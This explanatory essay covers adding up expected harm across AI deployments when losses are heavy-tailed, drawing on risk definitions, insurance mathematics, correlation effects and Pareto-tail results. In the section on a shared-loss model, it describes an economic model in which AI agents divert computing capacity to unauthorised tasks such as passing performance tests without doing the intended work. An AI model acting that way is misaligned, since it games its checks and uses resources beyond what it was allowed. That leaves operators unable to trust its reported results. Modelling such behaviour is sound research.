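# Adding up expected harm across many AI deployments when losses are heavy-tailed

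## What it means to add up harm across AI deployments

An AI deployment is one AI system in use in one setting over a stated period, such as a company's customer-service agent over a year. One way to measure the total risk from AI is to estimate the expected harm of each deployment and add the results. Expected harm is an average, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and summing the products. Insurers traditionally start from the same kind of average when pricing cover for fires and car accidents. The method is harder to trust when a few rare losses are large enough to outweigh all the others, and AI may cause some losses of that kind.

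### Risk as probability times severity

Official definitions of AI risk combine how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act's wording matches ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international product-safety standards.

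Defining risk as a "composite measure" or "combination" of probability and severity doesn't specify that the two should be multiplied. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) consider several readings of "combination", the Act's term. The simplest is expected risk, which is the sum of probability times severity over all possible events. Under a severity-first reading, a regulator screens systems by how bad the harm could be and estimates probabilities only for those above a threshold. They argue that the Act is closer to the severity-first reading because it bans some uses, such as real-time biometric identification by police in public places (with exceptions), regardless of how probable the harm is.

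Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, commit to the expected value. CENTRY is a framework for monitoring AI systems after release, and it defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified time horizon. In symbols,

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω),

where ω stands for one possible outcome, p(ω) for its probability and L(ω) for the amount of harm it would do. Banerjee and Raju present this as consistent with NIST's definition. It is also narrower, since one number replaces two. A certain loss of $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million both give R = $100.

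### Deployment, harm and loss

Two companies can run the same model and face very different expected harm if one lets it refund up to $50 without approval and the other lets it refund up to $50,000. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) therefore assesses a configured system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. A deployment is one such system operating over a stated period.

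The probability of harm depends heavily on the period it covers. Gil Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of harm in any one interaction is usually low, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where every step carries the same hazard h. So an agent with a 1-in-5-million chance of a harmful error per conversation, holding 100,000 conversations a year, has about a 2% chance of making at least one such error that year. Using the per-conversation figure in an annual total would understate the risk by a factor of about 100,000.

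Harm means any damage, to anyone. Srivastava separates it from failure. A limit on the payment server can stop a mistaken refund before any money moves, and a system that works exactly as designed can still hurt people, or help a user who means to. For harm that does begin with a failure, Srivastava splits the expected loss into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm.

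Safeguards enter mainly through the middle factor, though a limit on refund size also lowers the severity.

A loss is harm measured in one unit, such as dollars or deaths. Losses can be added only if they share a unit, and choosing that measure includes deciding whose harm to count. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when to deploy language models, warns that a loss figure covering only the operator's costs (refunds, fines, legal exposure) omits harm to users and third parties. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds could show a small loss on such a measure, or even a profit.

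Adding up harm also requires a way to compare unlike harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level severity scale that sets physical harm and financial loss side by side. The "substantial" level goes up to 99 casualties and $100 million, and the "severe" level up to 1 million deaths and $10 billion. If the upper limits within each level are treated as equivalent, a casualty is worth about $1 million at the first level and a death about $10,000 at the next. This inconsistency matters little for ranking risks, but it makes the scale useless for adding them.

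Some harms are hard to price. Gil Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission, in its impact assessment of the AI Act, concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. But they also cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man for unlawfully sending his personal data abroad. Srivastava declines to convert non-monetary harms so that they can be added to financial ones. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) go further and prefer ranks to numerical severity scores, which they consider often arbitrary or inconsistent. An analyst can still add up harms by keeping separate totals, one in dollars and one in deaths, instead of a single figure.

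Actuaries break a loss down into frequency, which is how often harmful events occur, and severity, which is how large the loss is when one does. The expected cost of insurance claims is the expected number of claims times the expected amount per claim, according to the actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018). The available tests for AI measure frequency much more than severity. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare the safety of models, and found that 166 rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates and just 36 distinguish between levels of severity. A pass/fail rate resembles a frequency, but it is measured per test question, and test questions are not a fair sample of what users ask.

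### A thousand refund agents and one outlier

Suppose an agent that issues refunds, the kind of system in Srivastava's synthetic walkthrough, has a 2% chance each year of making a mistake that costs $10,000, and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $10,000 = $200 a year. This is an average over many such agents, of which about one in fifty loses $10,000 in a given year and the rest lose nothing.

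A thousand such agents have an expected total loss of 1,000 × $200 = $200,000, which is close to the actual loss in a typical year if the agents fail independently. In that case, about 20 of them will make the mistake in a typical year. In more than 19 years out of 20, the count will be between 11 and 29, for a total loss of $110,000 to $290,000.

One more agent might have access to something far more dangerous than a refund account, with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. Its expected annual loss would be $1 million, five times that of the other thousand agents together, and would raise the expected total from $200,000 to $1.2 million. The loss record would be very unlikely to show this increase. There is a 99.99% chance that ten years would pass without a loss from this agent, and the average annual loss over those years would still be about $200,000. If the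 large loss did occur, it would be more than 80,000 times the expected total for the year.

The result also depends on a probability that nobody could check against such a record. If that probability is 1 in a million, the extra agent adds $100,000 in expected harm, half as much as the other thousand agents combined. If it is 1 in 10,000, the extra agent adds $10 million, fifty times as much as the others combined.

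### Mean, median, skew and heavy tails

The mean of a set of losses is their sum divided by their number, and an expected loss is the mean of a probability distribution of losses. Half the outcomes fall below the median and half above. For the thousand refund agents, the mean and median annual totals are both about $200,000. Adding the extra agent raises the mean to $1.2 million but leaves the median at about $200,000.

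Ordinary insurance claims can show a similar gap. In a chapter of *Loss Data Analytics*, Edward Frees examines a Wisconsin fund that insures the property of local governments. In 2010, 403 of its 1,110 policyholders made at least one claim. Frees calculated the average claim for each of these 403 and found that the median of these averages was $4,951, while the mean was $56,330. A single claim of about $12.9 million explains much of the difference. Frees estimates that it made up nearly half of the year's total claim amount, and without it the mean would drop to about $24,300. The average claim across all policyholders, including those with no claims, had fallen every year from $9,695 in 2006 to $4,572 in 2009, then jumped to $20,452 in 2010.

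A distribution is skewed when one side stretches out further than the other. Losses usually skew to the right, with many small ones, a few large ones, and a mean above the median. But we can infer little about extreme losses from skew alone. In an exponential distribution, for example, the probability of exceeding a given loss falls by the same proportion with each additional dollar. With a mean of $10,000, its median is about $6,900, so it is clearly skewed. Yet the chance of a loss above $100,000 is only about 1 in 22,000, and a loss above $1 million effectively never happens.

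Being heavy-tailed is a stronger property than being skewed. A loss distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of very large losses falls more slowly than exponentially. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart require that, for every positive μ, the ratio of P(loss above x) to e^(−μx) has no upper bound as x grows. The exponential distribution is skewed but fails this test, so it is light-tailed. Nair and colleagues warn that people sometimes use "heavy-tailed", "fat-tailed" and "long-tailed" as synonyms and sometimes to mean different things. The best-known heavy-tailed distributions are power laws, in which a tenfold larger loss is always less likely by the same factor.

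*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) observes that no one weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, compares shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can rarely attack many people at once, so the total number of victims depends on all the attacks together. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may account for most of the forest lost.

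By the strict definition, no loss with a maximum is heavy-tailed, because the probability of exceeding the maximum is zero. That excludes even the $100 billion agent, along with any real loss that has a physical limit. But the maximum does little to help someone compute a total, because most of the mean can still come from events too rare for anyone to have seen.

### Who needs a total, and three questions about it

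A developer deciding whether to release a model has reason to consider every deployment customers will build on it, since no single customer is responsible for all of them. NIST advises organisations to halt development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. It does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so a developer who has added up the expected harm still has to choose a threshold to compare it with.

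Gil Gasiola and colleagues point out that when regulators set a limit on expected risk, an extremely severe harm can pass as minimal risk if its probability is low enough. A system with a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of a $100 billion loss has an expected loss of $100 a year, half that of a single refund agent. A limit on each system separately also doesn't account for how many systems there are.

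Insurers need a total to set premiums and reserves. The premium is the expected cost plus margins for riskiness, expenses and profit. The reserve is money set aside for claims not yet paid. *Introduction to Loss Data Analytics* explains that insurers must also hold enough capital to meet their obligations when these fall due. The outlier makes this difficult even if its probability is known exactly. Premiums equal to the expected loss of all 1,001 agents would bring in $1.2 million a year. After a century without the large loss, and ignoring interest, the insurer would have saved about $100 million towards a claim of $100 billion.

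Whether a total is any use to these people depends on three questions, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. Is the sum valid? This is a matter of probability theory: whether the expected losses of separate deployments, added together, equal the expected loss of the whole. It requires, among other things, that each expected loss be a finite number.
2. Can anyone estimate it? The example simply stipulates a probability of 1 in 100,000. A real analyst has to get that number from loss records, tests, models or expert judgment, and a short record cannot tell it apart from zero.
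3. Should it guide decisions? A person may accept that $1.2 million is the correct expected total and still refuse to treat a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million.

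## When expected harms can be added, and what the sum leaves out

The expected total loss from two deployments equals the expected loss from one plus the expected loss from the other, whether or not they tend to fail together. This rule, called linearity of expectation, has weak conditions, so the sum is often valid. But two groups of deployments with the same expected total can differ greatly in how much they lose in a bad year, and some harms depend on so many deployments at once that nobody can assess them one deployment at a time.

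### Linearity of expectation

Let A and B be the losses from two deployments over a year, and let each outcome ω, with probability p(ω), now describe the whole year for both of them. Then

E[A + B] = Σ (A(ω) + B(ω)) p(ω)

= Σ A(ω) p(ω) + Σ B(ω) p(ω) = E[A] + E[B].

Meyer (2013), in *Linearity of Expectation*, proves the rule by rearranging the terms of a sum. The proof doesn't require the failures to be independent because it never multiplies the probability of one by the probability of the other.

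LibreTexts' *Linearity of Expectation* illustrates the rule with dice. A fair die averages 3.5, so the total of two dice averages 7, even if someone links how they land, as long as each die stays fair. If they always show the same number, a total of 12 comes up one time in 6 instead of one in 36, but the average is still 7.

### What the sum requires

Srivastava states that expected losses from AI systems can be added if each is finite and no loss is counted twice. Some very heavy-tailed losses fail the first condition because their expected value is infinite.

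The losses also need a common unit, so an analyst who counts both dollars and deaths must apply the rule to each total separately.

Double counting is easy when deployments work together. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that one company's refund agent sends a mistaken $10,000 refund and another company's fraud-checking agent lets it through. If both companies record the full loss, their expected losses add up to $400 a year, but the true figure is $200. When nobody knows how much the records overlap, Srivastava puts the true expected loss between the largest entry and the sum of all the entries. The sum is therefore a safe upper bound, but it can be loose. With a thousand equal entries, it is a thousand times the largest entry.

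A total for all AI must also include every source of harm. Failure tests alone would miss misuse and harm from systems that work as intended. Misuse is especially hard to estimate because, as Srivastava points out, the number of attempts changes with the system and its safeguards.

### Two groups with the same expected total

If 10,000 deployments each have a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of losing $1 million, each has an expected annual loss of $100, and the expected total is $1 million. That total is the same whether the deployments fail independently or depend on a single shared fault, such as a bad update to a model they all use, so that either all fail or none do.

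| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of a total above $5 million | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Usual total when it exceeds $5 million | $6 million | $10 billion |
| Average total in the worst 1 in 1,000 years | $5.7 million | $1 billion |

A manager who looked only at the chance of losing more than $5 million would prefer the shared fault, because it causes such losses less often. The last row gives the opposite ranking because it averages over the worst cases, a measure actuaries call the expected shortfall.

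Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that adding more agents does not remove this kind of risk. In their model, each agent suffers its own independent harm, averaging μ, and a shared shock that has probability p and costs every agent M. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

where 1 − τ is the fraction of cases that count as the worst, and p is no larger than that fraction. For the shared fault in the table, M is $1 million, p is 1 in 10,000, 1 − τ is 1 in 1,000 and μ is zero. The result is $100,000 per agent, a thousand times the expected loss of $100, however many agents there are. With independent failures the figure is about $570 per agent for 10,000 agents, and it falls towards $100 as more join.

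Srivastava's remedy is to require at least one stress scenario for any system with authority to act at scale. The assessor describes a severe but plausible event, such as the failure of a shared component, and asks whether the organisation could withstand it. The assessor does not have to estimate the event's probability, but must complete the exercise even when the expected loss is low.

### Small correlations in large pools

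Real deployments probably fall somewhere between full independence and a single shared fault. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) show that even when any two risks are almost independent, a large pool of them may not behave almost as if all were independent. They use the term "micro-correlations" for correlations that are barely detectable in data, or undetectable, and show how adding up losses amplifies them.

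Take two separate pools of n deployments each. Suppose every loss has variance σ² (the average squared distance from its mean) and every pair of losses has correlation ρ, and so covariance ρσ². There are n² ways to pair a deployment in one pool with a deployment in the other, so the covariance between the two pool totals is n²ρσ². Each pool total has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation between the pools:

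nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.01, two pools of 10 deployments each have a correlation of 0.09. The correlation rises to 0.50 for pools of 100 and 0.91 for pools of 1,000. A company that holds two pools of 1,000 therefore gets little protection from having the second.

A rare shared fault is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. In the example of 10,000 deployments, suppose each one's yearly chance of failure is 100 in a million, with 99 in a million coming from its own faults and 1 in a million from a fault that all of them share. Any two deployments then have a correlation of about 0.01. The shared fault accounts for $10,000 of the expected total of $1 million, but for 99% of the variance. The chance that it would cause no failures in a century is 99.99%.

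Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, looked for the same effect in US flood insurance claims, adjusted for each county's income. They drew 500 random pairs of counties and found an average correlation of 0.04. Tested individually, 91% of the correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. When they compared the total losses of one random group of 100 counties with those of another, the average correlation rose to 0.23. With 500 counties in each group, it reached 0.71.

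These figures are lower than the simple formula predicts. With ρ at 0.04, the formula gives a correlation of 0.81 between groups of 100 and 0.95 between groups of 500. The exact version uses the average covariance divided by the average variance, and a few counties with enormous losses can raise the average variance and so lower the result. The formula also requires a finite variance, which flood losses may not have. Kousky and Cooke found that combining counties in groups of 50 did little to thin the tail of flood losses, as one would expect if the variance were infinite. Crop losses had a thinner tail and fit the formula better. Their average correlation was 0.13 between counties and 0.88 between groups of 100, compared with a predicted 0.94.

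Even a modest correlation can make a pool much more expensive to insure. Kousky and Cooke consider 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim, so expected claims total $1 million. To keep the chance of insolvency at 0.5%, the insurer needs about $1.26 million if the claims are independent and $9.1 million if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. (They assume that total claims follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for the correlated case.) To raise $9.1 million from premiums, the insurer would have to charge each customer about nine times the expected claim. In their example, a homeowner with $20,000 would pay at most about twice the expected claim, so the insurer could not sell the policies.

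Nobody has measured how strongly losses from AI deployments correlate in general, but Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Averaging over more and more models could not reduce the variance of what remained below 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. If the models had been independent, the variance would have shrunk towards zero.

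The correlation was stronger between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Buying models from several companies may therefore give less independence than it seems to. But the experiment covered only seven models, and it measured trading decisions, some of them sensible, rather than losses. The results are a reason to doubt independence, but they don't provide a value of ρ to use for customer-service agents.

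### Harm that depends on other deployments

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, distinguishes three ways for many policies to lose money together. Many businesses may depend on the same few model providers. An outside event, such as a court ruling that expands liability, may raise losses for otherwise unrelated companies. Or the agents may interact, as when one bank's agent deals with another's.

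Expected losses can still be added when one event, such as a provider failure or a court ruling, affects many deployments, as long as each estimate includes that deployment's share of the loss. Interactions between deployments are harder to handle. Suppose two shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, and customers lose $1 million, though neither agent would have done harm alone. Two assessors who each tested one agent in isolation would both report zero expected loss, so their estimates would add up to zero.

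Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. Kousky and Cooke mention "demand surge", the rise in rebuilding costs when a disaster like Hurricane Katrina damages many buildings at once. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites a study that detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals immediately after a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. When one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can take patients to another, but that becomes harder when a third of hospitals have trouble on the same day.

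In such cases the expected total depends on whether deployments fail together. In the example of the 10,000 deployments, a failure might cost $1 million when few others fail but $3 million when thousands do. The expected total would still be about $1 million if failures were independent, but $3 million if they shared one fault. Linearity still holds, but the shared fault raises each deployment's expected loss from $100 to $300, and studying that deployment alone could not show which figure was right.

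Agents that respond to each other raise the same difficulty. Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet in which each agent does the harm it would do alone plus a fixed fraction of the average harm done by the others. If each agent would do $100 of harm alone and the fraction is one half, the average harm h must satisfy h = 100 + h/2, so h is $200, twice what testing each agent alone would show.

Nagaraj and Lee also let the fraction rise under stress, as it might if agents defer more to each other when they are short of time. If it rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.8 in a crisis, average harm jumps from $125 to $500 across the whole fleet at once, even if every agent runs a different model. They prove that this can happen under their assumptions, but they do not estimate the fraction for real agents.

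Security breaches that spread from agent to agent have a threshold. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of random connections, a breach's reach depends on how many others each compromised agent would compromise on average. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, if that number is 0.9, a breach reaches about 10 agents on average. If it is 1.5, a breach that takes hold reaches about 5,800. A few more connections per agent can therefore multiply the total harm, and testing the agents one by one would not reveal this increase.

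### A model of one shared loss

Pinter's paper contains a simple model of a loss that many firms' AI agents cause together. The firms hand computing capacity to agents, which divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a performance test without doing the intended work. The chance of a shared loss is

q(X) = 1 − exp(−ξX),

where X is the capacity that agents divert across all firms, and ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. Capacity that does its intended work adds nothing to X, however much of it there is.

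Pinter derives the formula by supposing that several firms rely on the same software service. Diversion causes incidents at an average rate of λX, and each incident has a probability s of disrupting the service for everyone. The number of disruptions follows a Poisson distribution with mean ξX, where ξ = sλ, so the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−ξX). Pinter assumes that the loss is the same size whether there is one disruption or several.

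Suppose 1,000 firms each have agents that divert one unit of capacity, ξ is 0.001, and the shared loss is $10 billion. Then ξX is 1, the chance of the loss is 63%, and the expected loss is $6.3 billion. There are at least three ways to calculate how much of this expected loss is due to one firm.

| Measure | One firm | Multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if only this firm's agents diverted capacity | $10.0 million | $10.0 billion |
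| Marginal contribution: the fall in expected loss if this firm's agents stopped | $3.7 million | $3.7 billion |
| Equal share of the expected loss | $6.3 million | $6.3 billion |

Only the equal shares add up to the right total. Assessing each firm alone overstates the total, because the loss can happen only once and several firms may each do enough to cause it. The firms' marginal contributions add up to too little, because when one firm stops, the others may still cause the loss. The two pricing agents' marginal contributions add up to too much: stopping either agent would prevent the whole $1 million loss, so the sum is $2 million.

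The three measures nearly agree when the total risk is small. If ξ were 0.00001, the chance of the loss would be about 1%, and the three totals would all be between $99 million and $100 million. Adding up separate assessments is then a good approximation, even for a shared loss.

The right measure depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to stop one firm's agents needs the marginal contribution, because that is how much expected harm would disappear. Someone dividing the cost of a compensation fund needs shares that add up to the total. Both figures differ from what the firm itself stands to lose. If the 1,000 firms split the loss equally, stopping one firm's agents would reduce that firm's own expected loss by about $3,700 and the total across all firms by $3.7 million.

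The firm owners in Pinter's model ignore this effect on others because each is too small to change the shared risk noticeably. In one illustration, they install 1 unit of AI capacity, while human welfare would be highest at about 0.86. In a second version of the model, which has two sectors, adding capacity can reduce the risk. If device makers add AI capacity that does its intended work, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. That makes useful work more attractive to the agents in software firms, and total diversion falls.

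The agents' behaviour also depends on the shared risk. When the loss is more likely, the expected profit from useful work falls but the agents' reward for passing tests does not, so they divert more, which makes the loss even more likely. With ξ at 5 and 1 unit of installed capacity, Pinter finds three possible equilibria, in which agents divert about 0.03, 0.35 or 0.87 units. The formula gives the chance of the shared loss as about 14%, 83% and 99% respectively. The firms, their agents and their capacity are the same in all three, so a list of deployments would not be enough to determine the total expected harm.

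Pinter chose those values to show that several equilibria are possible. When he asked frontier AI models for plausible values, their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence about real firms because the estimates were judgments rather than measurements.

An analyst who wants only the total can add over events instead of deployments, which avoids having to divide up a shared loss. Expected losses can be added over any list that covers the total exactly once. For the 1,000 firms, the list would have one entry per firm for the harm its agents do on their own, plus a single entry of $6.3 billion for the shared loss. Estimating the shared loss requires knowing how much capacity agents divert across all the firms, which no firm could work out from its own records.

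## How heavy tails change the total

An analyst can count every harmful event exactly once and still be unable to compute the total expected harm. The expected loss from a single event may be infinite, or it may depend on losses too rare to appear in any record. Both problems occur in the Pareto family of heavy-tailed distributions, where one parameter determines which problem the analyst faces.

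### The Pareto distribution

A Pareto loss is never smaller than some minimum m. Its probability of exceeding a larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (x/m)^−α.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. A loss above 1,000 is a hundredth as likely as a loss above 100 if α is 2, and a tenth as likely if α is 1.

The mean of any loss equals the area under the graph of P(X > x) against x. For a Pareto loss, the graph stays at 1 until x reaches m, which gives an area of m. If α is greater than 1, the falling part adds m/(α − 1), so the mean is αm/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the graph falls so slowly that the area, and therefore the mean, is infinite.

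Even when the mean is finite, it is very sensitive to α. With a minimum loss of 1, the mean is 6 if α is 1.2, 11 if α is 1.1 and 21 if α is 1.05. The median rises only from 1.8 to 1.9 over the same range, so two sets of incidents can have similar typical losses but very different means.

### The single big jump

Suppose two independent losses add up to exactly 10,000. If both come from the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum of 1, there is a 99.9% chance that one of them makes up more than 90% of the total. If both are exponential with the same mean, every way of splitting the 10,000 is equally likely, so the chance is 20%.

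Probability theorists call this pattern the principle of a single big jump. *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks, describes it as a "folklore fact" and turns it into rigorous statements. The principle still has no agreed definition, according to *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015), but every version includes the idea that a sum most likely becomes large because one of its terms is large.

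The pattern is clearest for subexponential distributions. If n independent losses come from one of these, then for very large x,

P(total > x) ≈ n × P(one loss > x).

The factor n appears because any of the n losses could be the one that makes the total large, as *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* explains. The right-hand side is also roughly the chance that the largest loss exceeds x. For example, with 500 incidents and α = 1.1, the chance that at least one incident costs more than 1 million is about 1 in 8,000, and the chance that the total exceeds 1 million is almost the same.

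Foss, Korshunov and Zachary's *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* includes the Pareto, the lognormal and some Weibull distributions in this class. A lognormal loss has a finite mean and variance, so one loss can make up most of the total in a very bad year even when the expected total is well defined.

The approximation applies only to totals far above the usual ones, and how far depends on both the tail and the number of losses. It also assumes the losses are independent, so when one fault hits thousands of deployments, an analyst should count the combined damage as a single loss before applying the formula. Within those limits, someone estimating the chance of a disastrous year can nearly ignore small incidents and ask how often a single event could do that much damage.

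### Why the observed average is usually too low

Suppose losses from AI incidents follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $1,000. The median loss is about $1,900 and the mean is $11,000. If x is measured in thousands of dollars, losses above x contribute a share x^−0.1 of the mean, which falls very slowly as x grows.

| Losses above | Share of incidents | Share of the mean | Chance that 500 incidents include none |
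|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 13 | 79% | almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 78% |
| 1 million | 1 in 4 million | 25% | 99.99% |
| 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 10% | over 99.99% |

Half the expected loss comes from incidents that cost more than $1 million, and a record of 500 incidents has a 78% chance of containing none of them. Records without such a loss average about $5,500 per incident, half the true mean. Records that do contain one can greatly overestimate the mean, since a single $20 million loss would add $40,000 to the average of 500 incidents.

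These errors average out to zero across all possible records, but an analyst has only one record, and its average will probably be too low. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that totals of heavy-tailed losses generally approach a stable distribution instead of a bell curve, and that stable distributions can be very lopsided. For Pareto losses with α between 1 and 2, the stable distribution implies that a fraction 1/α of large records have an average below the true mean. At α = 1.1, that is 10 out of 11 records.

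More data makes the average loss more accurate, but only slowly when the tail is this heavy. When losses have a finite variance, the typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of incidents, so four times as much data halves it. With α = 1.1, the error shrinks with the eleventh root, so halving it takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as much data. The median record of 500 incidents has an average loss of about 5.7, and the median record of a million incidents has an average of about 8.4, still well below the true mean of 11.

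AI systems also change. A company that waited for a million incidents would be averaging over models it had long since replaced, so the slow convergence matters more here than for a risk that stays the same for decades.

### When the mean is infinite

A simple process can produce losses with an infinite mean. Suppose a faulty agent costs its operator $1,000 a day until someone notices. Each fault has a fixed daily chance p of being noticed, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Averaging over p, the chance that a fault lasts more than t days is 1/(t + 1). Half of all faults end on the first day, but the expected duration, and therefore the expected loss, is infinite because a few faults are almost impossible to notice.

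The expected loss in this example is infinite even though every individual loss is finite, so the average of the observed losses tends to keep growing as more data comes in. For Pareto losses with α = 0.8, collecting 16 times as many incidents would typically make that average roughly twice as large. Chen and Wang warn that methods based on the law of large numbers, such as Monte Carlo simulation, do not work for these losses. A simulation would always produce a finite average, but its size would depend on how long the program ran.

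Linearity of expectation still holds formally, since infinity plus any finite number is infinity, but an infinite total is useless for comparing choices. If one deployment out of a thousand has an infinite expected loss, closing the other 999 leaves the expected total unchanged, and so does halving the chance of an incident at the remaining one. The expected shortfall is also infinite, because it averages over the same tail. The Value-at-Risk, the loss exceeded only with a stated small probability, remains finite.

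An analyst can sometimes rank two options even when both have infinite expected losses. Chen and Wang adapt an "overtaking criterion" from economics, which compares the losses percentile by percentile and adds up the differences. A safeguard that halves every possible loss ranks as better under this method, even though the expected loss is still infinite. The method ranks options but doesn't give a total that someone could compare with a budget.

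### When spreading exposure makes things worse

Diversification normally reduces risk. Suppose two companies face independent losses with the same distribution and a finite mean. If each agrees to pay half of their combined loss, each company's expected loss stays the same, but its actual loss becomes less variable.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that sharing losses increases risk when the losses are independent and Pareto-distributed with α of 1 or less. For every x above the minimum loss, a company's loss is more likely to exceed x if it shares such losses than if it keeps a single one. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore keep the single loss, as long as their way of comparing risks gives a definite answer for infinite-mean losses.

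The case of two losses with α = 1 and a minimum of 1 shows why. A single loss exceeds x with probability 1/x. A company that pays half of each of two losses pays more than x whenever either loss exceeds 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The chance that at least one of them does so is

2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²,

which is greater than 1/x for every x above 1. The true chance is higher still, because two moderately large losses can also add up to enough. At x = 2, sharing raises the chance from 50% to 64%. At x = 100, it raises it only from 1% to 1.03%.

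The proof extends this argument to any number of losses by adding them one at a time. It then covers smaller values of α by raising each loss to the power 1/α. This function curves upward, so the average of the transformed losses is at least as large as the average loss raised to the same power, and the inequality still holds.

For very large losses, the single big jump gives a simpler explanation. A company that takes a tenth of each of ten losses, instead of all of one, has ten chances of being hit, but each loss must be ten times as large to cost it the same amount. A loss that large is 10^α times less likely, so sharing multiplies the chance of an extreme loss by about 10^(1−α).

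| Tail index α | Effect of ten equal shares on the chance of an extreme loss |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | rises by 58% |
| 1 | almost unchanged |
| 1.1 | falls by 21% |
| 1.5 | falls by 68% |

Diversification shifts gradually from useful to harmful as α falls past 1, and its benefit is already weak at α = 1.1. But the complete reversal, in which sharing losses raises the probability of exceeding every threshold, can't happen when the mean is finite. The mean is the area under the graph of P(X > x), so raising that graph everywhere would raise the mean, but sharing identically distributed losses leaves the mean unchanged.

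Chen and colleagues also cover losses that occur only after a rare triggering event, which is closer to the case of an AI deployment that loses nothing in most years. Under their conditions, the Value-at-Risk of a pool also exceeds the sum of its members' separate figures, so a company that sets its reserves by adding up those figures will hold too little.

The theorem also implies that independent failures can be worse than a shared fault. In the earlier example of 10,000 deployments that could each lose $1 million, a shared fault made the worst years much worse. But if the losses are Pareto with an infinite mean, the total of 10,000 independent losses is more likely to exceed any given threshold than the total when a shared fault causes the same loss in every deployment.

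A company probably could not act on this. The comparison assumes that splitting work equally among ten AI systems cuts the possible loss from any one system to a tenth. That is reasonable for shares in an insurance contract, but a system that handles a tenth of a company's work may still have access to all of its customer data. In that case, using ten systems adds chances of a disaster without making any disaster smaller, whatever α is.

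### Later extensions and a reinterpretation

The first theorem compares a shared portfolio only with a single loss. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, compare portfolios with each other and find that risk increases with each step towards more equal shares, and with each loss added to an equally divided pool. They prove the same result when one type of common shock makes the losses rise together, so it does not depend on full independence. For profits, diversifying is better, which they suggest could explain why venture capital firms back many start-ups even if the firms are not averse to risk.

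Other work extends the result beyond Pareto losses. *Stochastic dominance for linear combinations of infinite-mean risks* (2025) gives a general condition that also covers Fréchet distributions, which describe the largest of many heavy-tailed observations. Vincent allows the losses to have different distributions in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2026). He compares spreading exposure across the losses with putting it all on one, chosen at random with probability equal to its share of the exposure.

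Vincent's results apply directly to faults that last until someone notices them, because the paper analyses the distribution that these faults' durations follow. Equal shares in several such faults are worse than a single fault at every threshold. A 10/90 split between two faults is not always worse, since its weighted average has a 46% chance of exceeding 1.9 days, compared with 50% for a single fault. An infinite mean is necessary for splitting to be worse at every threshold, but this example shows that it is not sufficient.

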